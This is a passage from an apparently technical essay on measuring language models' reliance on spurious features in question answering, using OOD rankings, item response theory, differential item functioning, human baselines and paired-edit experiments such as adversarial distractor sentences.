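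Confidence regularisation may raise OOD scores through distillation. Utama and colleagues note that distillation alone is known to improve performance, and Mikula and colleagues report no model trained with distillation alone. The gain is also mostly on Natural Questions, where F1 rose by an average of 5.9 points, compared with a rise of 1.3 on TriviaQA and a fall of 0.2 on AdversarialQA. LearnedMixin's losses are mostly on Natural Questions too. Mikula and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using word distance, and chose several of them by performance on AdversarialQA, so separate tuning might improve the results for other features.

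### Can an OOD dataset identify the least biased model?

Štefánik and colleagues asked whether ranking models by OOD accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by reliance on shortcuts. They took five popular models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and trained five more. They measured each model's relative drop in accuracy for five features, and left out answer position and subject position because these had no significant effect on most of the models. The OOD datasets were TriviaQA, AdversarialQA, Natural Questions, NewsQA and SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results.

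Answer length accounts for 42% to 65% of each model's total drop. The study has no human baseline, but the 2024 results for annotators correspond to a relative drop of 15% to 16% on this feature. Nine of the ten models have a smaller drop than that. The last two columns of the next table give the average and rank without answer length.

| Model | Drop for answer length | Average drop, five features | Rank | Average drop without answer length | Rank |
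|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large (downloaded) | 11.0% | 3.6% | 1 | 1.8% | 1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 12.1% | 3.9% | 2 | 1.9% | 2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large (downloaded) | 11.4% | 4.1% | 3 | 2.2% | 4 |
| T5-Large | 15.0% | 4.7% | 4 | 2.1% | 3 |
| RoBERTa-Base (downloaded) | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5 | 2.9% | 5 |
| XLM-R-Large (downloaded) | 10.2% | 4.8% | 6 | 3.5% | 8 |
| XLM-R-Base, distilled (downloaded) | 13.0% | 5.0% | 7 | 3.0% | 6 |
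| RoBERTa-Base | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8 | 3.2% | 7 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 11.7% | 5.2% | 9 | 3.6% | 9 |
| BERT-Base | 16.8% | 7.2% | 10 | 4.7% | 10 |

T5-Large moves ahead of DeBERTa-v3-Large, and XLM-R-Large falls from sixth to eighth. The top two and bottom two models do not change. Judging by their names, the downloaded models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, so comparisons with the other five are less exact.

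This changes one of the study's practical warnings. Choosing a model by its accuracy on NewsQA or Natural Questions would lead to T5-Large, which the paper reports is 23% more dependent on shortcuts than ELECTRA-Large. But the published averages for the two models differ by 29%. Excluding answer length reduces the difference to 17%, and T5-Large has the smallest drop of all ten models on word distance.

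The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are in the same order, −1 if they are in reverse order, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For ten models, a value of 0.81 means that roughly nine out of ten pairs of models are in the same order. The paper gives two different values for TriviaQA (0.81 and 0.87) and for AdversarialQA (0.76 and 0.78). The next table uses the lower values, which come from the paper's full correlation matrix and match a recalculation from the published ranks. The table's last column shows τ recalculated without answer length, averaging each model's ranks as the researchers did.

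| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with average shortcut rank | τ without answer length |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that some OOD datasets reveal reliance on shortcuts better than ordinary accuracy on SQuAD does, and others much worse. When answer length is excluded, the first conclusion no longer holds, because SQuAD does at least as well as any OOD dataset. The second still does, since SearchQA and Natural Questions have little relation to the shortcut ranking. This may be because their passages contain unusual formatting that affects some models more than others. With only ten models, chance can move τ by about 0.25, so the differences among the top four rows are not reliable in either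 column.

The high correlations may also reflect overall accuracy. More accurate models tend to do well on every dataset, and they also tend to have smaller relative drops because they have fewer errors to distribute. A dataset could then rank models in the same order as their shortcut scores without testing for shortcuts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in out-of-distribution benchmarks. Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data often rises together across models, but the paper shows that this can be an artifact of averaging different kinds of unfamiliar examples. A model can therefore have a high out-of-distribution score overall and still fail on one kind of example.

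The researchers also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its average drop on SQuAD's questions. The drop was 2.8% after training on AdversarialQA, 3.1% on NewsQA, 3.2% on SQuAD, 3.2% on Natural Questions, 15.3% on TriviaQA and 16.2% on SearchQA. They conclude that a dataset can be good for evaluation and bad for training, with TriviaQA as the main example. The high figure for TriviaQA agrees with the 2024 experiment, where about three quarters of the increase over SQuAD came from answer length. Measuring relative drops also makes the contrast larger, because a model trained on TriviaQA is much less accurate on SQuAD to begin with.

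### Similar comparisons for newer models

Researchers also compare accuracy between groups of questions without using this score. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests. Three strong language models try to choose the right option without seeing the question, and the toolkit takes a majority vote. It then examines how they reached their answers, because a correct choice could come from a flaw in the options or from legitimate reasoning about them.

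The two ways of grouping questions give opposite results. Models are much more accurate on questions they can also answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on questions the toolkit flags as having a shortcut. This is probably because the first grouping also collects questions that are easy for other reasons, since a model that knows the subject well can often guess the question from the options. The accuracy gap then partly measures how easy each question is for that model, which is the same problem the human baseline is meant to prevent on SQuAD.

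## Can difficulty be controlled question by question?

Comparing a model's gap with a human gap doesn't show whether the model and people missed the same questions. Suppose both miss 10 of 100 questions with near answers and 20 of 100 with far answers. Difficulty could explain the model's errors if it missed the same questions as people, but would be a poor explanation if it missed questions that people found easy. Both gaps would be 10 points in either case.

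A logistic model can use this extra information because it describes each answer separately:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b − γx

Here θ is the ability of the person or model answering, b is the question's difficulty, and x is 1 if the feature is absent and 0 if it is present. The quantity of interest, γ, is how much the log-odds of a correct answer fall when the feature is absent. With θ = 2, b = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the log-odds are 1.5 (an 82% chance of a correct answer) when the feature is present and 0.7 (a 67% chance) when it is absent.

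The formula can include several features, each with its own γ. If far answers also tend to be long, the regression can estimate the effect of distance among answers of similar length. It can also use the distance itself, without a threshold.

### Why one model's answers are not enough

The estimate of γ depends on where the difficulties come from. In the example, the log-odds without the feature are 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, but they would also be 0.7 if the question's difficulty were 1.3 and γ were zero. For any value of γ, some set of difficulties gives the same predictions. So if a researcher estimates the difficulties freely from the same model's answers, γ is not identified, meaning that no amount of data can distinguish one value from another.

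Statistical software may still return an estimate, because many regression models assume that difficulties vary randomly around a single average. This assumption treats the two segments as equally difficult on average, which is the point in dispute, so the estimate is little more than the raw gap expressed in log-odds.

Testing more models helps, but it can identify only the differences between their γ values. If one model has a γ of 0.8 and another has 0.3, a researcher can estimate the difference of 0.5 from their answers. But values of 0.5 and 0, or 1.5 and 1.0, would fit those answers just as well, with the difficulties adjusted to match. To determine the actual values, the researcher needs some answerers whose γ is known or assumed. Using people as the baseline amounts to assuming that their γ is zero.

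### People as the reference group

Item response theory (IRT), a branch of test statistics, estimates ability and difficulty together from many people's answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is the formula above without the feature. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) also uses two extended versions. One multiplies θ − b by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. The other adds a minimum chance of success from guessing. If that minimum is 25%, someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. Guessing matters less when the answer is a span from a passage, because there are many possible spans.

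Testing organisations use related methods to look for differential item functioning (DIF), where a question is easier or harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. They compare a reference group with a focal group, the one they suspect is at a disadvantage. To look for a model's weaknesses, researchers can use people as the reference group and models as the focal group. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies the method to human learners and six chatbots to find where assessments are most vulnerable to AI misuse.

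In the following invented example, 200 people and 200 models answer one question whose answer is far from the question's words. Their scores on the other questions divide them into two levels of ability.

| Score on the other questions | People correct | Models correct | People's odds ÷ models' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 150 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2.25 |
| High | 45 of 50 (90%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 2.25 |
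| Everyone | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.89 |

Models do slightly better overall, but only because more of them have high scores. At each level of ability, they do worse than people.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, describe the usual way to combine the levels, the Mantel-Haenszel statistic. At each level, it multiplies the number of people who were right by the number of models that were wrong, and divides by the total number of answerers. Here this gives 90 × 30 / 200 = 13.5 and 45 × 30 / 200 = 6.75. The same calculation with people wrong and models right gives 6 and 3. The combined odds ratio is

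α = (13.5 + 6.75) / (6 + 3) = 2.25

Testers convert α to −2.35 × ln(α), which is −1.9 here. The negative sign means the question favours the reference group. Sizes below 1 count as negligible, and sizes of at least 1.5 count as large if they are also significantly greater than 1. With a standard error of about 0.66, this question's size of 1.9 is not significantly greater than 1, so its DIF counts as intermediate even with 400 answerers.

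Maeda and Lu note that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of examinees per group for each question, and perhaps thousands. SQuAD has only a few annotators per question, so it can't support this analysis for individual questions. A researcher can, however, pool all the questions without the feature and estimate one common effect:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b − γxm

where m is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. Now γ measures how much more a model loses than people do when the feature is absent. The segment accuracies reconstructed earlier allow a rough estimate for word distance. BERT-Base's gap was 0.85 in log-odds and the annotators' was 0.40, so γ is about 0.45. On far answers, BERT-Base's odds of a correct answer are therefore about 36% lower than they would be if it had lost only as much as people.

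This assumes that difficulty shifts everyone's log-odds of answering correctly by the same amount. If far questions have higher discrimination than near ones, weak answerers' log-odds drop more on them than strong answerers' do, even if nobody uses the feature. The comparison also depends on the other questions in the dataset. If most of them have near answers and models exploit closeness on them, the models' total scores partly reflect the shortcut, so matching people and models by total score overstates the models' ability.

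### What can cause DIF besides a shortcut?

A question can change in difficulty even when its content stays the same. Dhar and colleagues tested 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam. They compared versions of the same test in different languages, rather than people with models. To allow for some languages being harder overall, they aligned each version with the English one using anchor items, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rankings changed least across languages.

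On average, 48.3% of the other MGSM questions and 31.8% of the other Global MMLU questions had significant DIF relative to English. On those questions, the shift would change a model's 50% chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). A single difficulty per question was therefore not enough for the models tested, even though the translations were supposed to have the same meaning. These models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might have fewer problems with translated questions.

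The choice of anchors also matters for spurious features. If the anchors mostly have near answers, the other questions will show DIF against models that exploit closeness, whereas if they mostly have far answers, the same difference will appear as an advantage for those models on near questions. The models' answers alone don't show which set of questions is neutral.

DIF can also come from something a test is supposed to measure. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and maths questions written for US state tests in grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its wording, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. The wording explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared.

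Many of the influential words reflected minor areas of the curriculum. Words such as "summarize", which tended to appear in writing questions, favoured female students, probably because girls do better at writing than boys with the same total score. Writing is part of the test, so this DIF would not be a reason to remove the questions. Maeda and Lu also warn that the links are correlational. Deleting "read the following story" from a question with DIF may not reduce the DIF, because one group may be better at reading stories.

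The same is true of word distance. Questions with far answers may more often require a reader to work out what "he" or "it" refers to. A model that is worse at this than people with the same total score will show DIF on these questions, even if it doesn't favor the nearest plausible answer. The estimate of 0.45 for BERT-Base is therefore evidence of a weakness that people don't share to the same extent, but a shortcut is only one possible cause.

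### Difficulty measured on a national exam

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) has much better human data than SQuAD. Its maths questions come from South Korea's college entrance exams between 2014 and 2025, and 339 of them have published error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. These rates come from the public educational broadcaster's learning platform, which collects answers from a large share of examinees after each exam. With 100,000 examinees, the standard error of an error rate is at most 0.16 percentage points.

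Park and colleagues averaged many models' accuracy on each question, then compared how well the examinees' error rate and the number of points the examiners had assigned to the question (three or four) predicted that average. The table gives R², the share of the variation in average accuracy between questions that each measure explains.

| | Examinees' error rate | Examiners' points |
|---|---|---|
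| Models answering without extended reasoning | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Models answering with extended reasoning | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Human error rates predict models' accuracy better than the examiners' points do, but they leave 73% of the variation unexplained when the models don't use extended reasoning and 82% when they do. Sampling error in the human rates can't account for this. Differences in the test conditions may explain some of it. For examinees, 203 of the questions were multiple-choice, while the models had to produce an answer without seeing the options. Students in different tracks also took different papers, so a question's error rate depends partly on how able the students in that track were. Item response theory could adjust for this if each student's answers were public, but only the totals are.

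The rest of the unexplained variation presumably includes the effects of weaknesses that models don't share with people, such as relying on a shortcut or misreading a diagram.

Human difficulty also becomes less useful as models improve. When GPT-5.1 answered without extended reasoning, its error rate rose by 7.4 points for every 10-point rise in the human error rate. With extended reasoning, it rose by 1.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro reached 99.4% accuracy at its highest setting, or about two errors in 339 questions, so there were almost no errors for any measure of difficulty to explain.

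The human error rates can still help reveal differences that overall accuracy doesn't show. Park and colleagues calculated the share of easy and hard questions on which each model's error rate was higher than the examinees', then measured how much each share fell after a first step up in reasoning. The share fell by 18 points more on hard questions than on easy ones for GPT-5.1, but by 4 points less for GPT-5. Yet the two models had nearly the same accuracy at their highest reasoning settings, 93.2% and 94.1%.

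### Difficulty estimated from other models

Running many models is much cheaper than recruiting people, and models' answers predict other models' accuracy very well. Park and colleagues found that disagreement among models on a question explained 79% of the variation in average accuracy without extended reasoning and 77% with it. But this measure is circular, because if a share p of the models answers correctly, their disagreement is roughly p(1 − p), which depends on the same accuracy it is supposed to predict. Disagreement in one reasoning condition explained between 47% and 60% of the variation in accuracy in the other.

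The remaining predictive power is still a problem for detecting shortcuts, because models may share weaknesses. Suppose ten models all lose 1 log-odds on questions with far answers because they exploit closeness. Difficulty estimated from their answers will then be 1 log-odds higher for those questions. If an eleventh model uses the same shortcut, controlling for this difficulty gives an estimated γ of zero. A researcher who controls for model-derived difficulty can therefore detect only whether a model relies on a feature more than the other models do.

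In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty as the share of reference models that get it wrong. When they study one model, they leave it out of the reference group so that its own errors don't count towards the difficulty. This removes the direct circularity, but weaknesses the model shares with the reference models still affect the measured difficulty.

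They also tested how much the choice of reference models matters. They split eight models into two groups of four and used each group to rank 500 problems from each of two maths datasets by difficulty. The correlation between the two groups' rankings was 0.519 on HARP and 0.849 on E2H-AMC. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, because four models can produce only five levels of difficulty.

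The difficulty for all eight models correlated less strongly with the human difficulty labels, at 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC. On E2H-AMC, difficulty therefore correlates much more strongly between models than between models and people. Unless the human labels are very noisy, some problems seem to be hard for multiple models for reasons that don't apply to people. Bao and colleagues caution against interpreting their measure as intrinsic or human difficulty.

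Using thousands of models removes most of the sampling error but not this difference. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used the Rasch model to estimate question difficulty from the results of up to 5,000 language models. They had another language model suggest what made some questions harder than others. They also asked people which of two questions was harder on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what an ambiguous word or gap in a sentence refers to. People agreed with the model-derived order for 73.4% of the pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67.

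For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, many of the explanations were about the work involved in solving a problem. Problems that required several steps, each using earlier results, were 1.5 log-odds harder than the rest. The largest difference among the five leading explanations was for problems whose reference answers appeared to be wrong. These were 3.7 log-odds harder, though they made up only 1% of the test questions. A correct answer to such a problem counts as an error, so a faulty answer key can look like extreme difficulty.

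Another possibility is to have language models imitate people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, had models simulate 536 students taking a 15-question test on subtracting fractions. Without any description of the students, Gemini 3.0 Flash with extended reasoning produced a difficulty ranking of the questions that correlated at only 0.24 with the ranking from 536 real students. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the prompt specified which of five skills each simulated student had mastered, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills also matched that of the real students. However, matching the mix required the real students' answers.

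The simulated students were also too similar to one another. Without skill descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five patterns of right and wrong answers, while the real students produced 267. This method would be harder to apply to reading comprehension, which has no equally clear list of skills to give the model.

Simulated readers may also fail to make the mistakes people make. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares models' probabilities for multiple-choice options with the options people chose. Large models were good at predicting the correct answer but bad at predicting which wrong answers would mislead people. In the Tesla question, a simulated reader might rarely choose Gospić even if many hurried people would. A baseline built from such readers would underestimate how much distance affects people, and so overestimate how much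 of a model's gap is peculiar to models.

### Three annotators leave most of the confounding behind

Using human annotators avoids these problems, but a few annotators are not enough to measure the difficulty of an individual question precisely. If 80% of people would answer a question correctly, the share measured with three annotators has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3) = 0.23, or 23 percentage points. There is a 51% chance that all three answer correctly, which makes the question look as easy as one that everyone gets right.

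Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this when each noisy measurement serves as a control. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduced it to 0.33, because days with the same rating still differed in temperature. Across 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to have a significant effect of their own in 92% of cases.

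A larger sample makes such false findings more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal 5% error rate would find an effect that wasn't there. When random error made up 60% of the variation in the measurements, the rate was 48% for 3,000 observations with correlations of 0.3, and 76% for 30,000 observations with correlations of only 0.2. More data strengthens the evidence that some association remains, but it doesn't show that the association comes from the confounder. SQuAD's development set is large enough for this to be a serious concern.

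The invented example from the beginning shows how large the remaining gap can be. The model in that example did not use the feature and had a 9-point gap only because segment B had fewer easy questions. Suppose each annotator is as likely as the model to answer each question correctly. A researcher groups the questions by how many annotators got them right, compares the two segments within each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of segment B.

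| Annotators per question | Gap remaining after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 points |
| 1 | 7.7 points |
| 3 | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points |
| 30 | 0.3 points |

With three annotators, the adjustment removes only about a third of a gap that is entirely due to difficulty. The researcher would wrongly attribute the remaining 5.9 points to the feature. The groups are still unbalanced because, among questions that all three annotators answered correctly, those from segment B are more likely to be hard, since hard questions are more common in that segment.

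The simpler comparison of two gaps avoids this error. The annotators' gap in the example is also 9 points, so subtracting it from the model's gap leaves zero. Each annotator's luck on individual questions mostly cancels out over thousands of questions. A logistic model can also avoid the error if it estimates difficulty from the answers of people and models together, instead of treating each annotator score as the true difficulty. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which also account for measurement error.

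These methods still provide little information about individual questions. If a model misses a question that all three annotators answered correctly, the question may be easy for people, or the annotators may have been lucky.

### When the feature makes a question harder for everyone

So far, we have treated difficulty as a confounder, but the feature may also cause difficulty. When an answer is far from the question's words, a reader has to keep more of the sentence in mind and consider more possible answers. If this extra work makes questions harder for people, controlling for human difficulty removes part of the effect of distance.

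If the log-odds of a correct answer had fallen only as much for BERT-Base as for the annotators, its accuracy would have dropped from 84.9% on near answers to 79.0% on far ones. It actually dropped to 70.7%. Under this adjustment, difficulty accounts for 5.9 of the 14.2 points lost, and the other 8.3 are not explained by difficulty.

If the far questions are harder for people only because their wording is also more complicated, the 5.9 points are not an effect of distance, and the adjustment correctly removes them. But if distance itself makes the questions harder, by the same amount for people and BERT-Base, all 14.2 points are an effect of distance. Removing 5.9 of them, which statisticians call over-control, would underestimate how many errors the model would avoid if the answers were closer. The 8.3 points would still be a reasonable estimate of how much more distance affects BERT-Base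 than it affects people.

People and models give the same answers in both cases, so a regression on those answers can't distinguish the two cases. The adjusted gap is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of distance, because the same analysis can both undercorrect, due to noisy difficulty estimates, and overcorrect, due to over-control. To separate the effect of distance from that of wording, a researcher has to change the distance while keeping the rest of the question the same.

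## Does editing the question remove the difficulty problem?

A researcher can change the distance by editing the passage and asking the question again. For example, the researcher could change the church passage to read "St. Kazimierz Church, which many visitors to the district stop to photograph (1688-1692)". The question and the correct answer stay the same, but nine words now separate the answer from the name. If a model gets the original right and the edited version wrong, the reason can't be that the researcher switched to a different, harder question. Each question is its own control, so the researcher doesn't need the difficulty estimate that a regression would require.

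### Comparing the two versions

Suppose a researcher edits 1,000 questions in this way and a model gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Right when the answer is far | Wrong when the answer is far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the answer is near | 780 | 90 | 870 |
| Wrong when the answer is near | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 87% to 81%. The 880 questions with the same result in both versions cancel out, so the effect of the edit depends only on the other 120. If r is the number of questions that the model gets right only in the near version, s the number it gets right only in the far version, and n the number of questions, then

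effect = (r − s)/n = (90 − 30)/1,000 = 6 points

The standard error is √(r + s − (r − s)²/n)/n, or 1.1 points. Two separate sets of 1,000 questions with the same accuracies would give a standard error of 1.6 points, because each set would have its own random mix of easy and hard questions.

Pairing also makes γ, the loss in log-odds when the feature is absent, identifiable from one model's answers. Both versions of a question have the same difficulty, so difficulty cancels out of the logistic model, and the estimate of γ is ln(r/s) = ln(90/30) = 1.1. The two overall accuracies differ by only 0.45 in log-odds, because averaging over easy and hard questions shrinks a gap on this scale. An estimate from pairs therefore can't be compared directly with a gap between two segments.

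The table also contains evidence about reliance, since 12% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, twice the net effect. Some of those changes may be noise, because many models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Asking the original question twice shows how many answers change without any edit.

The inserted clause separates the dates from the name, but it also makes the passage longer. A control version could put the same clause at the end of the passage, which adds the same length but keeps the dates beside the name. If the model loses 6 points with the clause in the middle and 1 point with it at the end, about 5 points of the loss come from the distance between the name and the dates.

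Other edits are harder to limit to a single change. To put "Prague" next to "Tesla", a researcher might write "Tesla left for Prague". But the original sentence refers to Tesla as "him" and mentions Gospić, so this edit also removes a pronoun and a competing city. The model might improve because of any of the three changes.

Editing removes differences in difficulty between questions, but even a clean edit can make a question harder for everyone. The 6 points may therefore include a loss that people would share. Measuring that loss requires people to answer both versions too.

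### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang ran an early experiment of this kind on sixteen SQuAD models and on people. They kept each question and passage but added a sentence to the end of the passage that resembled the question without answering it. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A version of BiDAF that had answered correctly then changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

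To make such sentences, a program swapped some of the question's names, numbers and adjectives for similar or opposite ones, invented an answer of the right type and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other crowdworkers removed sentences that contradicted the real answer. This left up to five sentences per question. The main test used whichever sentence gave the worst score, and a milder test picked one at random.

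| F1 | Original passage | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the sixteen models | 75.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| People (majority vote of three) | 92.6% | 89.2% | 79.5% |

The human drop of 13.1 points in the main test comes mostly from choosing the worst result. Suppose people make a careless mistake on 5% of questions whatever the passage says. The chance of at least one mistake over five versions of a question is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The test with a random sentence is a fairer comparison, and in that test people lost 3.4 points while models lost 28.8.

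When the four most closely studied models went from a right answer to a wrong one after the sentence was added, 96.6% of the wrong answers were words from that sentence. For people the share was 27.3%, so most of their new errors were unrelated to the sentence. This is also good evidence that these models often could not distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that shares its words.

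Pairing doesn't settle which scale to use, however. In points, the models' drop is more than eight times the human drop. In log-odds, if F1 is treated as a share of correct answers, it is only about three times as large.

In a more extreme test, Jia and Liang searched for strings of ten words, usually gibberish, that would mislead a particular model. The average F1 of four models fell to 6.7%. The search needs too many queries to run on people, so this larger drop has no human baseline.

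They also retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, which raised its F1 on the main test from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the passage and used different invented answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. A good score on edited questions may therefore apply only to that particular edit.

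### Removing a wrong answer

Edits can also test an explanation for errors that a model has already made. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) lets users define a group of questions with an exact query, check the model's accuracy on the whole group, and then rewrite all the relevant passages with one rule. Exact definitions matter because people interpret informal ones very differently. When experts tried to reproduce an error category from its published description, their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors.

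Wu and colleagues found that 192 of BiDAF's errors, 5.7% of the total, fit the popular explanation that the model identifies the type of answer a question needs but is misled by another name, date or number of the same type. On average, though, having others of the same type in the passage made almost no difference. BiDAF's exact match was 79% on questions with such passages, compared with 80% on all questions whose answer was a name, date or number.

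They then replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with "#" in each of the 192 passages. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF had chosen John Debney, who arranged an earlier version, so they replaced his name. BiDAF's answer became correct in 91 cases (48%) and changed to another wrong answer in 56 (29%). In the other 45 (23%), it chose the same place, which now contained only "#". The competing answer's identity can't explain those 45 errors, though its position might.

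The 91 corrected answers are about 2.7% of all BiDAF's errors, half the share suggested by the original group. Even that may overestimate the errors due to a shortcut, because deleting a wrong option makes a question easier for anyone. A careful reader who had narrowed the choice to two people and guessed wrong would also get it right once the wrong person was removed. All 192 answers were also wrong to begin with, so any edit that changed the model's answers could only raise its accuracy. Replacing some other word in the same passages would show how many of the 91 corrections would have happened anyway.

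*TACRED Revisited* (2020) applies the same procedure to relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people or organisations in a sentence are connected. Its groups also include both correct and incorrect answers, which prevents researchers from blaming errors on a feature that the model usually handles well.

### Planting a cue during training

Researchers who plant a feature themselves know it is irrelevant to the task, whereas they have to argue this for a feature like word distance. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. The training rewarded correct final answers. In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cues included a tag resembling a web index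 entry and an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

They then gave the model maths problems with and without the cue. The effect is the rate of web searches with the cue minus the rate without it. The last column shows the same difference for a model trained on the same questions without any cue.

| Cue | Maths problems | Searches with the cue | Searches without it | Difference | Difference for a model trained without cues |
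|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |

A web search helps little with a maths problem, and the cue has almost no effect on the model trained without it. The extra searches must therefore come mainly from an association learned in training.

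Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the largest effect. On GSM8K, the web index tag raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, from 84.4% to 83.0%, while the model trained without cues lost 2.4 points. An agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a score based on errors, such as prediction bias, may not detect this kind of reliance.

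An edit can itself make a question harder, as the answer tags show. They lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 8.6 points in the model trained with them and by 5.2 points in the model trained without them. The instruction itself seems to hurt accuracy, which leaves about 3.4 points of the larger drop to attribute to the learned association. Like the human readers in Jia and Liang, the model trained without the tags shows how the edit affects an answerer that never learned the shortcut.

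The association formed only under some conditions. Yang and colleagues varied the share of the cue's training appearances that came with factual questions. For the answer tags on DeepMath, the extra searches fell from 21.7 points when that share was 100% to 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. When cues that looked like computer code were attached to the factual questions instead, they added at most 3.5 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the largest effects are far bigger than any in the control models.

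### A red herring in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, used paired versions of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to test 38 language models. One version of each problem contained an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the correct answer unchanged. Each version also came with and without a request for an explanation, and every model answered all four prompts five times. The analysis fits this equation to the 45,402 scored answers:

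correct answer = effect of the red herring + effect of the explanation request + their interaction + a constant for each model + a constant for each problem

A separate constant for each problem absorbs differences in difficulty. Adding these constants raises the share of variance explained from 10% to 38%, but changes the estimated effect of the red herring only from −12.4 to −12.3 points. Difficulty strongly affects accuracy, but it can't bias the comparison because every problem appears about equally often with and without the red herring.

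Of the 38 models, 37 were less accurate with the red herring. The 95% interval for the average loss is 7.6 to 17.6 points. It is wide despite the large number of answers because they cover only 60 problems. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment tested only language models, so it can't show how many points a graduate student would lose if given the same passage. The comparison version also has no neutral passage of equal length, so some of the loss could come from the extra text rather than its misleading content.

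The loss also varied with difficulty. In a separate call, each model rated the original problems from 1 to 10 without solving them.

| Model's rating of the original | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with the red herring | Loss in points | Model never solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
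| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that the models rated as easy. This is partly because a model that never solves the original problem can't do worse on the edited version, and such cases are three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. The loss also shrinks with difficulty in log-odds, from 0.73 to 0.27, so the trend doesn't depend on using percentage points. But when Akimitsu kept only the problems that a model had solved at least half the time in their original form, the trend halved, from 1.8 points per step on the rating scale to 0.9, and was no longer statistically significant.

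Leaving out problems that a model rarely solved also changes the average loss:

| Cases included | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All cases with a difficulty rating | 12.6 points |
| Original solved at least once in ten attempts | 17.1 points |
| Original solved at least 20% of the time | 18.5 points |
| Original solved at least half the time | 21.4 points |

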